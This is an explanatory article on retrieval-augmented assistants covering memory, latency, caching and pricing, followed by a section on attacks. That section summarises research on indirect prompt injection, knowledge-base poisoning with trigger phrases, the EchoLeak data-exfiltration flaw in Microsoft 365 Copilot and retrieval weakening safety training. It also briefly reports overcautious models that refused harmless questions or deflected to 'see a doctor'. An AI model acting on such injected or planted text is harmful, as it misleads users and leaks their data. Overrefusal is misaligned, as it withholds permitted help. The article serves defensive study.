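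Goel and colleagues ran a similar test with 729 messages. With the history in context, the model wrote a helpful message 95% of the time, but 69% of the messages revealed at least one detail they shouldn't have. Mem0 revealed such details just as often, although only 77% of its messages were helpful. Extracting facts removes dates and context but tends to keep short statements such as "has diabetes".

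### Showing the model fewer memories

Showing the model only memories related to the question can reduce sycophancy and the use of unrelated memories, but it can also withhold helpful ones. *PersistBench* tested this by setting a minimum cosine similarity between the question and each memory. Raising the minimum from 0 to 0.6 cut the use of unrelated memories from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the share of questions on which models failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

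An automated search for the best prompt wording produced instructions that tell the model to judge how relevant each memory is and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. These instructions reduced both harms while preserving more useful personalisation than a prompt that told the model to ignore memories by default.

The researchers also had a second language model choose which memories to pass on. This lowered the use of unrelated memories from 50% to 31%, but the rate of missing useful ones rose from 19% to 27%. It barely changed sycophancy, probably because the beliefs that cause it are often on topic. If the employee has told the assistant that her network problems are always the router's fault, that belief is relevant to her next network problem, so any good filter will keep it.

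## What each layer adds in time and money

The employee's question is 50 tokens long, but the added layers bring the help-desk request to 12,550 tokens. The model must process all of them before it starts to answer, and the company pays for each one. The employee's wait depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the answer. The company's bill also depends heavily on how much processing the provider can reuse from the previous request.

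### Prefill and decoding

A model answers in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token. Most chatbots display an answer as it arrives, so users notice this part of the delay most.

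In both stages, an operation called attention relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, the model computes keys, which later tokens use to judge how relevant it is to them, and values, which hold the information they take from it. The model stores both in a key-value cache, so during decoding it has to compute them only for the newest token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the small model from earlier sections, the cache takes up

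2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

The first 2 is for the key and the value. The next three numbers are the model's layers, the sets of keys and values in each layer, and the numbers in each key or value. The last 2 is the bytes per number. The help-desk request would take up about 1.6 GB.

Most of the work in prefill grows in proportion to the input length L, but attention grows with its square, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones:

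prefill time ≈ aL + bL²

The constants a and b depend on the model and the hardware. In *SIFT*, Sanovar, Taneja and colleagues (2026) timed a large open model, MiniMax M2.5, on four Nvidia H200 processors. Attention took 11% of prefill time at 8,000 tokens, 47% at 64,000 and 63% at 127,000. When fitted to only the first figure, the formula predicts 50% and 66% for the other two, so it is a fair approximation. At the help desk's 12,550 tokens, attention would take only about 16% of prefill time, and each extra token would add roughly the same amount of time. The conversation history, which is 64% of the request, would therefore cause about two thirds of the wait for the first token.

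Longer input also slows decoding, because the model has to read a larger cache to generate each new token, but the effect is much smaller. Decoding time depends mainly on the length of the answer.

### Where the seconds go

Retrieval adds steps of its own before the model starts:

total delay = query embedding + search + reranking + prefill + decoding

Any security check that runs before the answer adds more time. Two recent systems show how much the division of time between steps can vary. Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *ShiftRAG*, timed a research system on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, timed a prototype assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It runs offline on an Android tablet and gives a small model three passages from medical guidelines.

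| System | Query embedding | Search | Reranking | Prefill | Decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftRAG | 0.13 s | 0.02 s | None | 2.64 s, including decoding | (included) | 2.79 s |
| Zanzibar assistant, graphics processor (GPU) | 1.7 s, including search | (included) | None | About 1 s | About 16 s | About 19 s |
| Zanzibar assistant, main processor (CPU) | 1.7 s, including search | (included) | None | About 22 s | About 19 s | About 43 s |

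The prefill time in the last row is what remains of the total after subtracting the other steps.

In ShiftRAG, generating the answer takes 95% of the time. Ko and colleagues attribute this to decoding, but they timed generation as a single step. The answers are usually only a few words long, so prefill could account for a good part of that time.

On the tablet, the slowest step depends on the processor. Prefill handles all the input tokens at once, so arithmetic speed limits it. Decoding handles one token at a time and spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, so memory speed matters more. The GPU is far faster than the CPU at arithmetic but has less of an advantage in reading memory, so switching from GPU to CPU adds about 20 seconds to prefill and only a few to decoding. As Ren increased the number of passages from zero to 15, the CPU's wait for the first token rose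 from 13 to 55 seconds, while decoding stayed between 14 and 23 seconds. With 15 passages, the GPU took only 3.5 seconds to produce the first token.

The tablet could not run the help desk's request. Ren limits the context to 4,096 tokens because rounding errors in the GPU's low-precision arithmetic turned answers into endless asterisks when the context exceeded about 5,000 tokens.

These timings underestimate the finished app's delay. Ren measured them with an older system prompt, under which the model answered about a third of questions with a short recommendation to see a doctor. The new prompt leads it to give actual guidance, which takes longer to generate. A system prompt can add more delay by lengthening the answer than by lengthening the input.

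Neither system reranks its search results. *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026) timed a conventional search with a reranker and found that reranking caused nearly all the retrieval delay. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) found that reranking and answer generation took most of the time. Dallaire (2025) confirmed in *Practical RAG Evaluation* that a reranker's delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidate passages. The extra time can be worth it. In Dallaire's tests on scientific papers, adding a reranker raised a measure of how many of the useful passages reached the top ten from 0.59 to 0.84.

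The network can add more delay than the computation. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that embedding a question takes 17 to 31 milliseconds with an open model on a local CPU, compared with a median of 232 milliseconds through Google's hosted service, where one request in 20 took more than 575. These delays are too short to notice in a single question, but research agents may search hundreds of times for one answer, and generation normally stops during each search, according to Zhang and Pei's *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). At 287 milliseconds per search, the figure in their example, 100 searches add about 29 seconds. Their software predicts what the model will need and starts the search early, which cut total delay by up to 43.5%.

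Extra calls to the language model add more time. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared four complete retrieval systems that used the same model to answer. The fastest took 0.70 seconds per question, and the retrieved text supported 52% of the claims in its answers. A standard system took 5.3 seconds and reached 74%. A third system, which checked its answers in up to three rounds, took 12.3 seconds and reached 91%. The most elaborate took 14.2 seconds and reached 92%, a gain over the third system too small to distinguish from chance.

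### Search in a growing collection

An exact search compares the question with every chunk, so search time grows in proportion to the collection. Scanning 63,650 passages took most of the tablet's 1.7 seconds. But *Retriever-Free Retrieval* reports that a workstation's graphics card embedded the question and searched 2.68 million passages, 42 times as many, in at most 0.08 seconds. At this scale, hardware affects search time far more than collection size does. Larger collections usually rely on approximate search, which skips most of the comparisons. Its search time grows more slowly than the collection, but it occasionally misses a close match.

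Delay increases much faster if a language model has to read more as the collection grows. GraphRAG's global mode, which answers from summaries of the whole collection, took 8.6 seconds with 40 documents and 163 seconds with 1,280, according to *LiteRAG* (2026). That paper's method limits how many facts it gathers for each question, and its cost stayed between $0.00028 and $0.00030 per question at every size tested.

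Embedding the documents takes longer than searching them, but the company only has to embed each version of a document once. The largest of three collections in *Retriever-Free Retrieval* took just over two and a half hours to embed on one graphics card.

### Prompt caching

In prompt caching, a provider keeps the key-value cache from one request and reuses it for later requests that begin with the same tokens. The model then runs prefill only on the tokens after the shared beginning, so the first output token arrives sooner. Many providers also charge less for the reused tokens.

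The discount for cached input varies widely by provider. OpenAI charged 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens with its GPT-5 models in March 2026, and Anthropic gave the same 90% discount on Claude, according to Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit. In August, Groq, which runs open models for developers, charged half price for cached input to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. io-net listed the same price for cached and uncached input to Google's Gemma 4.

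Caching works only up to the first token that differs. Beyond the first layer, a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one word near the start changes the stored numbers for everything that follows. If the help desk's system prompt opened with the current time, the provider could reuse almost nothing. Retrieved chunks placed before the history usually prevent the provider from reusing the history, because they change with nearly every question.

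Researchers have tried to avoid this by storing each document's keys and values separately, since many users' questions retrieve the same documents. But a document processed alone has no connections to the text before it, which makes answers worse. One method, CacheBlend, recomputes about 20% of the tokens to restore some of these connections, but it still lowered a small Llama model's accuracy on a set of long-document tasks by 68%, according to Sanovar and colleagues. Reading stored caches from disk can also take longer than recomputing them. On a recent Nvidia server, recomputing was faster for anything under 52,000 tokens.

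Sanovar and colleagues propose a method that stores only the places in each document where attention is strong, and computes attention only there. The first token arrived up to 1.71 times as fast, with average accuracy within 1% of normal processing. The method requires control over how the model runs, so a company that pays for access to a commercial model can only arrange its requests so that the parts that change come last.

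### The price of the help-desk request

The next table shows the cost of the help desk's input for 1,000 requests, one layer at a time, in the order used earlier. The gpt-oss-20b columns use Groq's August 2026 rates of $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.0375 per million cached tokens. The GPT-5 columns use Dallaire's November 2025 rate of $1.25 per million input tokens, with the 90% discount for cached tokens. Prices for newer models will differ, but the proportions depend only on the token counts and the discount.

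| Part | Tokens | gpt-oss-20b | With caching | GPT-5 | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current question | 50 | $0.004 | $0.004 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| System prompt | 1,000 | $0.075 | $0.038 | $1.25 | $0.125 |
| Memories | 1,000 | $0.075 | $0.038 | $1.25 | $0.125 |
| Conversation history | 8,000 | $0.60 | $0.30 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Retrieved chunks | 2,500 | $0.19 | $0.19 | $3.125 | $3.125 |
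| Total | 12,550 | $0.94 | $0.57 | $15.69 | $4.44 |

Without caching, the history is the most expensive part. With a 90% discount on cached tokens, the retrieved chunks make up 70% of the bill, although they are a fifth of the tokens. To cut costs further, a developer should then try retrieving less text before shortening the conversation.

These savings depend on the order of the parts in the prompt. If the software placed the chunks straight after the system prompt, only the system prompt could be reused from the cache. The GPT-5 bill would then be $14.56, and the saving would fall from 72% to 7%. Even with the right order, the table slightly overstates the savings, because the latest question and answer in the history are never in the cache yet. If they come to 350 tokens, they add about 40 cents to the last column.

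Groq charges four times as much for output as for input, so 1,000 answers of 300 tokens add 9 cents to the bill. At the prices Dallaire gives, reranking 50 candidates of 500 tokens each would cost $1.25 per 1,000 questions, more than all the input to gpt-oss-20b. If better ranking let the help desk send three chunks instead of five, it would save $1.25 with GPT-5 but only 7.5 cents with gpt-oss-20b. The savings would therefore cover the cost of reranking only with an expensive model, though better answers may still justify the cost.

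The memory row covers reading memories but not extracting them from conversations. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used a cheap model, GPT-5-nano, to extract facts for Mem0. The model read about 2.4 tokens and wrote 0.8 for every token of conversation, which cost 4.35 cents for a conversation of about 100,000 tokens. At that rate, extracting facts from 1,000 help-desk conversations of 8,000 tokens each would cost about $3.40.

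### When memory becomes cheaper than the full history

This extraction cost is worth paying, from a purely financial point of view, only if it saves enough input later. In their March 2026 study, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared the two bills for a user who asks N questions about the same long history:

cost of full history = first turn + (N − 1) × cached turn

cost of memory = one write + N × read

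With 101,601 tokens of history, the first turn cost $0.0265 with GPT-5-mini and each later turn $0.0036. Mem0 cost $0.0437 to write and $0.0013 per question to read. Setting the two bills against each other and solving for N shows that memory is cheaper when

N > (write − first turn + cached turn) / (cached turn − read)

N > (0.0437 − 0.0265 + 0.0036) / (0.0036 − 0.0013) ≈ 9.04

Memory therefore becomes cheaper than resending the full history at the tenth question, when the totals are $0.0568 and $0.0588. By the twentieth it is 26% cheaper. The break-even point is 13 questions for a history of 30,000 tokens and nine for 200,000 or 500,000. It levels off because writing memories and resending the history both cost more as the history gets longer.

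The result depends strongly on the cache. If every turn cost as much as the first, the same formula would put the break-even point at the second question. An employee who returns once a week is closer to this case, because the provider will probably have discarded the cache by then. The paper notes that real costs depend on the time between requests. The cheaper option also had far worse recall, as the LongMemEval scores in the previous section showed.

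Memory can also save time. According to Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, Mem0's developers reported that it cut the 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, by 91% on LoCoMo compared with processing the full history. Software can also extract new memories after it has sent the answer, so the user doesn't have to wait for this step.

### Memory costs in a growing conversation

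The March calculation assumes that the history is complete before the first question and never changes. In August, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Total Recall at What Cost?*, instead let artificial conversations grow to as many as 400 turns and measured the cost of each turn. If every turn adds L tokens and the software resends everything, the total input after N turns is

L + 2L + … + NL = L × N(N + 1) / 2

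A conversation of 400 turns at 200 tokens each is 80,000 tokens long, but the model receives about 16 million tokens in total.

The tests covered three memory systems. Mem0 extracts facts every ten turns and retrieves the ten most relevant. Hindsight also saves every ten turns and consolidates what it has stored. Mastra Observational Memory (Mastra OM) uses a model to condense messages into notes once 30,000 tokens of them have built up. Each system ran with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B, at low and medium reasoning effort. The accuracy figures come from a separate test with 665 LoCoMo questions.

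| System | Model and reasoning effort | Cheaper than full history from turn | Cost of 400 turns | LoCoMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | gpt-oss-20b, low | 82 | $0.44 | 32% |
| Mem0 | gpt-oss-20b, medium | 40 | $0.47 | 21% |
| Mem0 | Gemma 4, low | 0 | $0.17 | 50% |
| Mem0 | Gemma 4, medium | 0 | $0.17 | 52% |
| Mastra OM | gpt-oss-20b, low | 0 | $0.10 | 36% |
| Mastra OM | gpt-oss-20b, medium | 28 | $0.30 | 31% |
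| Mastra OM | Gemma 4, low | 50 | $0.33 | 43% |
| Mastra OM | Gemma 4, medium | 68 | $0.34 | 50% |
| Hindsight | gpt-oss-20b, low | 356 | $0.82 | 53% |
| Hindsight | gpt-oss-20b, medium | Never | $0.87 | 54% |
| Hindsight | Gemma 4, low | 60 | $0.27 | 49% |
| Hindsight | Gemma 4, medium | 61 | $0.27 | 50% |

The costs and break-even points are for 200-token messages. With 50-token messages, resending the history is cheaper, so memory takes longer to pay off. Mem0 with gpt-oss-20b at low effort broke even at turn 260 instead of 82. Hindsight with the same model never broke even and cost up to 3.3 times as much as the full history. The largest saving was with Mastra OM, where the full history cost 12.7 times as much.

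The one "never" in the table is for Hindsight, which would probably have broken even with another 26 turns. It was about one cent more expensive than the full history, but a fault in the provider's software had stopped the full-history measurement at turn 374.

A developer can't estimate these bills from the length of the conversation. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit fitted a formula to the input tokens C billed for each turn:

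log(C + 1) = a + p log(L + 1) + q log(t + 1)

Here L is the message size and t is the number of turns so far. For the full history, p and q were both close to 1, so doubling the message size or the number of turns roughly doubled the cost of a turn. On conversations left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions were off by 3–5% for the full history but by 18–69% for the memory systems. The memory systems' costs depend on what is already in the memory and on when the software reorganises it.

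The answering model mattered as much as the memory system. Mem0 cost about two and a half times as much with gpt-oss-20b as with Gemma 4, largely because gpt-oss-20b generated many more reasoning tokens while extracting facts and answering. More reasoning raised Mastra OM's accuracy by seven points with Gemma 4 but lowered it by five with gpt-oss-20b. It also lowered Mem0's accuracy with gpt-oss-20b by 11 points, probably because the reasoning used up tokens that the answer needed.

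Hindsight's rows are harder to interpret because a configuration error made it save memories with gpt-oss-20b in every run, so only the answering model changed. LoCoMo's conversations are all shorter than 20,000 tokens, so Mastra OM's accuracy may be a poor measure of the quality of its notes unless the test software made it condense the conversations early. The researchers report no accuracy for the full history, so this benchmark can't show how much accuracy a company loses by switching to memory.

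The March and August break-even points count different things, so they don't contradict each other. The March figure of ten is the number of questions asked about a finished history of 100,000 tokens. The August figure of 82, for Mem0, is the number of turns in a conversation that started empty and had reached only about 16,000 tokens by that point. The March study also used a cheaper model for extraction than for answering, paid for extraction once, and assumed a 90% discount on cached input. In August, the same model normally did both jobs, extraction continued throughout the conversation, and cached input to gpt-oss-20b was half price.

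The help desk's conversations run to about 8,000 tokens, so memory is unlikely to save much money within a session. It is useful there for recalling details from earlier sessions, such as last week's repair.

### Adding the layers one at a time

None of these studies adds a system prompt, retrieval and memory in turn to one model while measuring quality, delay and cost together. Ren comes closest, testing two system prompts with and without retrieval on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average share of the essential content in expert answers that the model included when answering 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya.

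| System prompt | No documents | Three retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8% | 12.6% |
| Redesigned | 32.8% | 27.9% |

The redesigned prompt, which told the model that it was speaking to a clinician and should give first-line treatment before advising a referral, raised the score by 15 points with or without retrieved passages. The passages lowered the score by about five points under either prompt and, on the tablet's CPU, raised the total delay from about 28 seconds to 43. A language model scored the answers. Neither column shows the bare model, because even the original condition had a system prompt. The app had no memory layer and, because it runs on the user's own device, no charge per request.

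The effects of the prompt and the documents added up in this test, but they may not in others. Levy and colleagues tested three improvements to retrieval separately and calculated that together they should raise the quality of search results by 47%. Combining all three raised it by only 17%, partly because two of them removed the same kinds of unhelpful passage. A developer who chooses techniques based on separate tests may therefore add the full delay of each one but get only a fraction of the expected benefit.

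Ren kept retrieval in the app despite the lower scores. Retrieval lets each answer cite a page of a medical guideline, which a midwife can check before she gives a drug.

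## Attacks through retrieved documents

Many collections include text that outsiders can write, such as web pages, emails and support tickets. Anyone who adds a document can try to change what the assistant tells other people, and a citation helps the reader only if the cited page is genuine. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) catalogued 38 attacks from 43 publications and found that the threats are concentrated where documents enter the collection, with 12 of the attacks starting there.

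Attackers use retrieved documents in two ways. In knowledge-base poisoning, they plant false content to change an answer. At the help desk, a planted ticket might give a fraudster's phone number as the one to call for password resets. In indirect prompt injection, they hide instructions in a document to change what the system does, for instance to make the assistant include another employee's details in its reply. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would still pass on the fraudster's number, because it is meant to use facts from retrieved documents. Accidental errors like those Yang and colleagues simulated can mislead a model in the same way, but an attacker can also design a document to be retrieved.

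### Two conditions for success

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search has to return it for the target question, and the text then has to lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. Hidden instructions face the same two hurdles. For a single document,

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(model acts on it, given that it is retrieved)

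Suppose an outsider's ticket reaches the top five chunks for 30% of questions about network passwords, and the model acts on it in 20% of those cases. The attack then succeeds on 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of such questions. But the ticket stays in the collection for everyone. If 20 employees ask about network passwords and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it works at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.06)²⁰ = 0.71

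Halving either probability would halve the rate per question but lower the 71% only to 46%. Real outcomes are not fully independent, because a ticket that fails with one employee will probably fail with others who ask in similar words. The true figure would therefore be somewhat lower.

Zou and colleagues confirmed that an attack rarely works unless the search retrieves the attacker's text and the text steers the model. On one set of questions, the search always retrieved texts that merely resembled the question, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to steer the model were never retrieved, and their success rate was 2%.

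### Hidden instructions

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues compared having a language model read untrusted text to running a stranger's program, because the text can take control of what happens next.

Greshake and colleagues described several ways for an attacker to get instructions into a model's context window. The attacker can put them on a public web page and wait for a search to find it, send an email that an assistant will read, or trick a user into copying text from a website into a chat. Instructions can also be hidden in an image, or tell the model to fetch a longer set from elsewhere. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, could read the page that a user had open in the browser. The researchers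 found that text on the page could control the chatbot even when the user could not see the text.

They listed possible consequences including data theft, fraud, distorted summaries and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. They also noticed that an attacker might only have to state a goal, since the model could work out the details of a conversation by itself. These demonstrations showed what could happen but did not measure how often it would.

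Many later studies measured success but skipped the search. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that they usually put the hostile text straight into the context window, which sets P(retrieved) to 1. One earlier attack on email systems added harmless company descriptions to its messages to get them retrieved, but in the 2026 paper's tests the search almost never returned them. The paper presents a more effective method that needs no access to the search model's internals, so a developer can't rely on the search to keep hostile text out.

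Once the text is in the context window, whether the attack works depends heavily on the model, as HiddenLayer's tests showed. Those tests used a fixed set of texts, and people who adapt their attacks can succeed more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts worked, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

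A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At a rate of 0.5%, 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who submits a ticket to a company's help desk may never learn whether the attack worked, which makes it harder to improve the next one. The competition tested agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer, so its rates may not apply to an assistant that only answers questions.

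Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, measured a much higher average of 71.4% for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B without added defences. Their attacker can only chat with the assistant or submit content through ordinary channels, such as product reviews and support tickets. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the average includes both instructions hidden in documents and attacks that the user types directly.

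### Planted facts

Zou and colleagues planted false passages in three document collections. Two came from Wikipedia, with 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages, and the third contained 8.8 million passages from the web. For each of 100 questions per collection, they chose a wrong answer and added five passages that supported it. In their running example, the question is who heads OpenAI and the wrong answer is Tim Cook.

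With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the system gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The attacker knew the question but could not see the collection, the search model or the language model. When the attacker could see the search model's internals, the rates were similar, at 97%, 94% and 90%.

These rates are so high partly because the attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five. For the 2.7-million-passage collection, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model usually read almost nothing that contradicted them. A model that accepts what five agreeing sources say is working roughly as its developers intended. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber the retrieved passages that give the correct answer.

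### Success in other collections

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 poisoning attacks under the same conditions and tested seven defences against them. The system used GPT-4o-mini and retrieved five passages. They also made medium and large expanded versions of each collection by adding more passages with the correct answers. The next table gives results for six of the attacks, none of which requires access to the language model's internals, on questions that people had typed into Google.

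| Attack | Goal | What the attacker knows | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | A chosen wrong answer | The question | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised for the search model | A chosen wrong answer | The question and the search model | 64% | 15% | 5% |
| Injected instruction, optimised for the search model | A chosen wrong answer | The question and the search model | 97% | 14% | 10% |
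| CorruptRAG-AK | A chosen wrong answer | The question | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamInject | A refusal to answer | The question | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| AgentPoison | A refusal whenever a trigger phrase appears | The collection and the search model, but not the question | 99% | 5% | 3% |

PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original collection was 62%, far below the 97% reported in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the different language model. All ten models they compared were vulnerable, though the Claude model resisted much better than the others.

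The drop from left to right comes largely from the search. For most questions in the original collection, the search returned only one passage with the correct answer, which left four places for planted passages. In the expanded versions, correct passages took most of the places, and any planted passages that got through had to compete with them. CorruptRAG-AK held up best because it makes each planted passage persuasive by itself.

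The number of documents that answer a question varies between companies and topics. A popular topic, such as setting up a new phone, may have dozens of pages that agree, as in the expansions, while a fix for a rare network fault may appear in a single old ticket, as in the original. An attacker therefore has the best chance with obscure questions, where employees are also less likely to find a wrong answer strange.

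Most of these attacks also depend on the attacker knowing the question. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which software used the earlier turns to rewrite each question before searching. The attacks became less effective, apparently because the rewritten questions matched the planted passages less closely. An attacker planting a ticket at the help desk would have to guess how employees will describe their problem, and rewriting would make that harder.

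### Chunking and reranking

The software may also cut up or discard a planted document before the model sees it. *Confundo* (2026) notes that researchers often tested earlier attacks on documents so short that chunking had no effect. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested PoisonedRAG with and without chunking and reranking. On the Google questions with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 88% of the time without those steps and 13% with them. The success rates of two other attacks fell from above 90% to 15% and 32%.

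Nie and colleagues explain the drop partly by how much of a document's similarity to the question survives when the software cuts the document up:

signal retention = similarity of the best chunk ÷ similarity of the whole document

In the tests, a reranker reliably promoted chunks that kept at least 70% of their original similarity. PoisonedRAG's documents typically kept only 32% when split into chunks of 128 characters, but about 71%, just above the threshold, with chunks of 512 characters.

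The help desk's 500-token chunks hold roughly 2,000 characters, four times as many as the largest chunks in that test. The false statement in a PoisonedRAG passage is only about 30 words long, so chunking would probably leave it intact. The reranker would then have to do most of the filtering, and Nie and colleagues' main comparison doesn't separate the effect of reranking from that of chunking.

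An attacker can also adapt to both cutting and reranking. Nie and colleagues designed an attack whose passages stay complete when cut and score highly with a reranker, and it succeeded on 92% of the questions. The attacker doesn't need the company's own search software, but the main version of the attack requires open models of a similar design to practise on. The 13% figure comes from an attack built for a simpler system, so it doesn't measure the risk that remains after a company adds reranking.

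### What counts as a success

Many poisoning studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. A reply such as "One document names Tim Cook, but this seems to be wrong" would therefore count. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage per question and tested Llama 3 8B. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, 60 of 100 replies contained the planted answer, but another language model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was uncertain about nine.

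Answers that reject the planted claim explain only part of the gap. Dahal and Xiong's results imply that at least 13 of the 100 answers already contained the attacker's answer before anyone planted anything. Some of these questions ask the model to choose between two named people or things, so a correct answer may well mention both.

Zou and colleagues checked the simpler method by hand and found it close to human judgement. With GPT-4, for example, the method gave 97% and the manual count gave 92%. Their system usually gave the model several planted passages that agreed, so the model was unlikely to mention the false answer and then reject it. The method is less reliable when one planted passage competes with genuine ones, which is the more likely situation at a company that checks what goes into its collection.

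Newer models still act on poisoned documents. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios on each of five models and reports success rates of 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. GPT-5.3 and Claude differ by two scenarios, too few to rank them. Claude broke a safety rule in only one of its 15 scenarios, so an attack can change its answer without making it do anything its safety training forbids. The three GPT models broke a safety rule in 33% to 87% of their scenarios.

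### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Security researchers at Aim Labs discovered the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published their findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. They called it the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI system, meaning that the victim did not have to open a link or take any other particular step.

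*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack that entered through a single email, whose sender needed no account at the victim's company. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, and the resulting answer got past a filter that removes suspicious links.

The attack crossed the boundary between the outsider's email and the company's private data. Copilot has strict rules about which files each user may see, but they did not stop it from using the victim's access on behalf of the email's author, because they check who is using Copilot and not who wrote the text it is reading. Aim Labs called this a "scope violation". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data".

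EchoLeak could send anything in Copilot's context window outside the company without the user clicking a link. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the usual version, the injected instructions make the assistant put private data into a link's web address, and the attacker's server receives the data when the user clicks the link.

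Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025. It rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and told customers they did not have to do anything. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, lists no version number for the affected product, which fits a service that Microsoft runs and repairs on its own servers. Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

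Willison attributes such leaks to a combination of three features: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. The help-desk assistant has the first two once it reads both employees' files and outsiders' tickets. If its chat window can also load images from any web address, it has the third, even though its developers never gave it a tool for sending messages.

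### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

Retrieval can also weaken a model's safety training even when nobody has planted malicious text in the documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, such as requests for help with malware. The models answered with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and another model judged whether each answer was safe. Eight of the 11 gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed very low.

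Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. Two models checked the retrieved text and found a harmful answer in 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs. Llama 3 8B gave an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the harmless ones. The overall rate is the weighted average:

0.053 × 0.315 + 0.947 × 0.079 = 0.092

The second term, for harmless sets, accounts for 82% of the unsafe answers.

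An and colleagues read a sample of these answers. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading a pursuit. In others, it added dangerous knowledge from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training mostly covers questions asked without documents, so a request to answer from documents doesn't trigger the same caution. Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

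The conditions with and without documents also used different instructions, so the instruction to answer from the documents might have caused some of the increase. A later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), helps to separate these explanations. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, related documents that lacked it, and random harmless documents. The table shows how often each model gave accurate harmful information.

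| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi 4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers judge the answers, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two classified it that way. Related documents raised the unsafe rate clearly for Qwen and slightly for Phi. For the other three models, the rate returned to about the level without documents or fell below it. The study therefore confirms An and colleagues' finding about harmless documents only for some models.

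Random documents produced the safest answers in every model, so longer input or an instruction to use documents is probably not enough to cause the problem. A model may decline only because it can't find the answer in the text, so this result doesn't show that random documents make a model better at identifying harmful requests. An and colleagues saw a similar effect in Gemma 7B, which looked safe with retrieval but also refused 22% of harmless questions.

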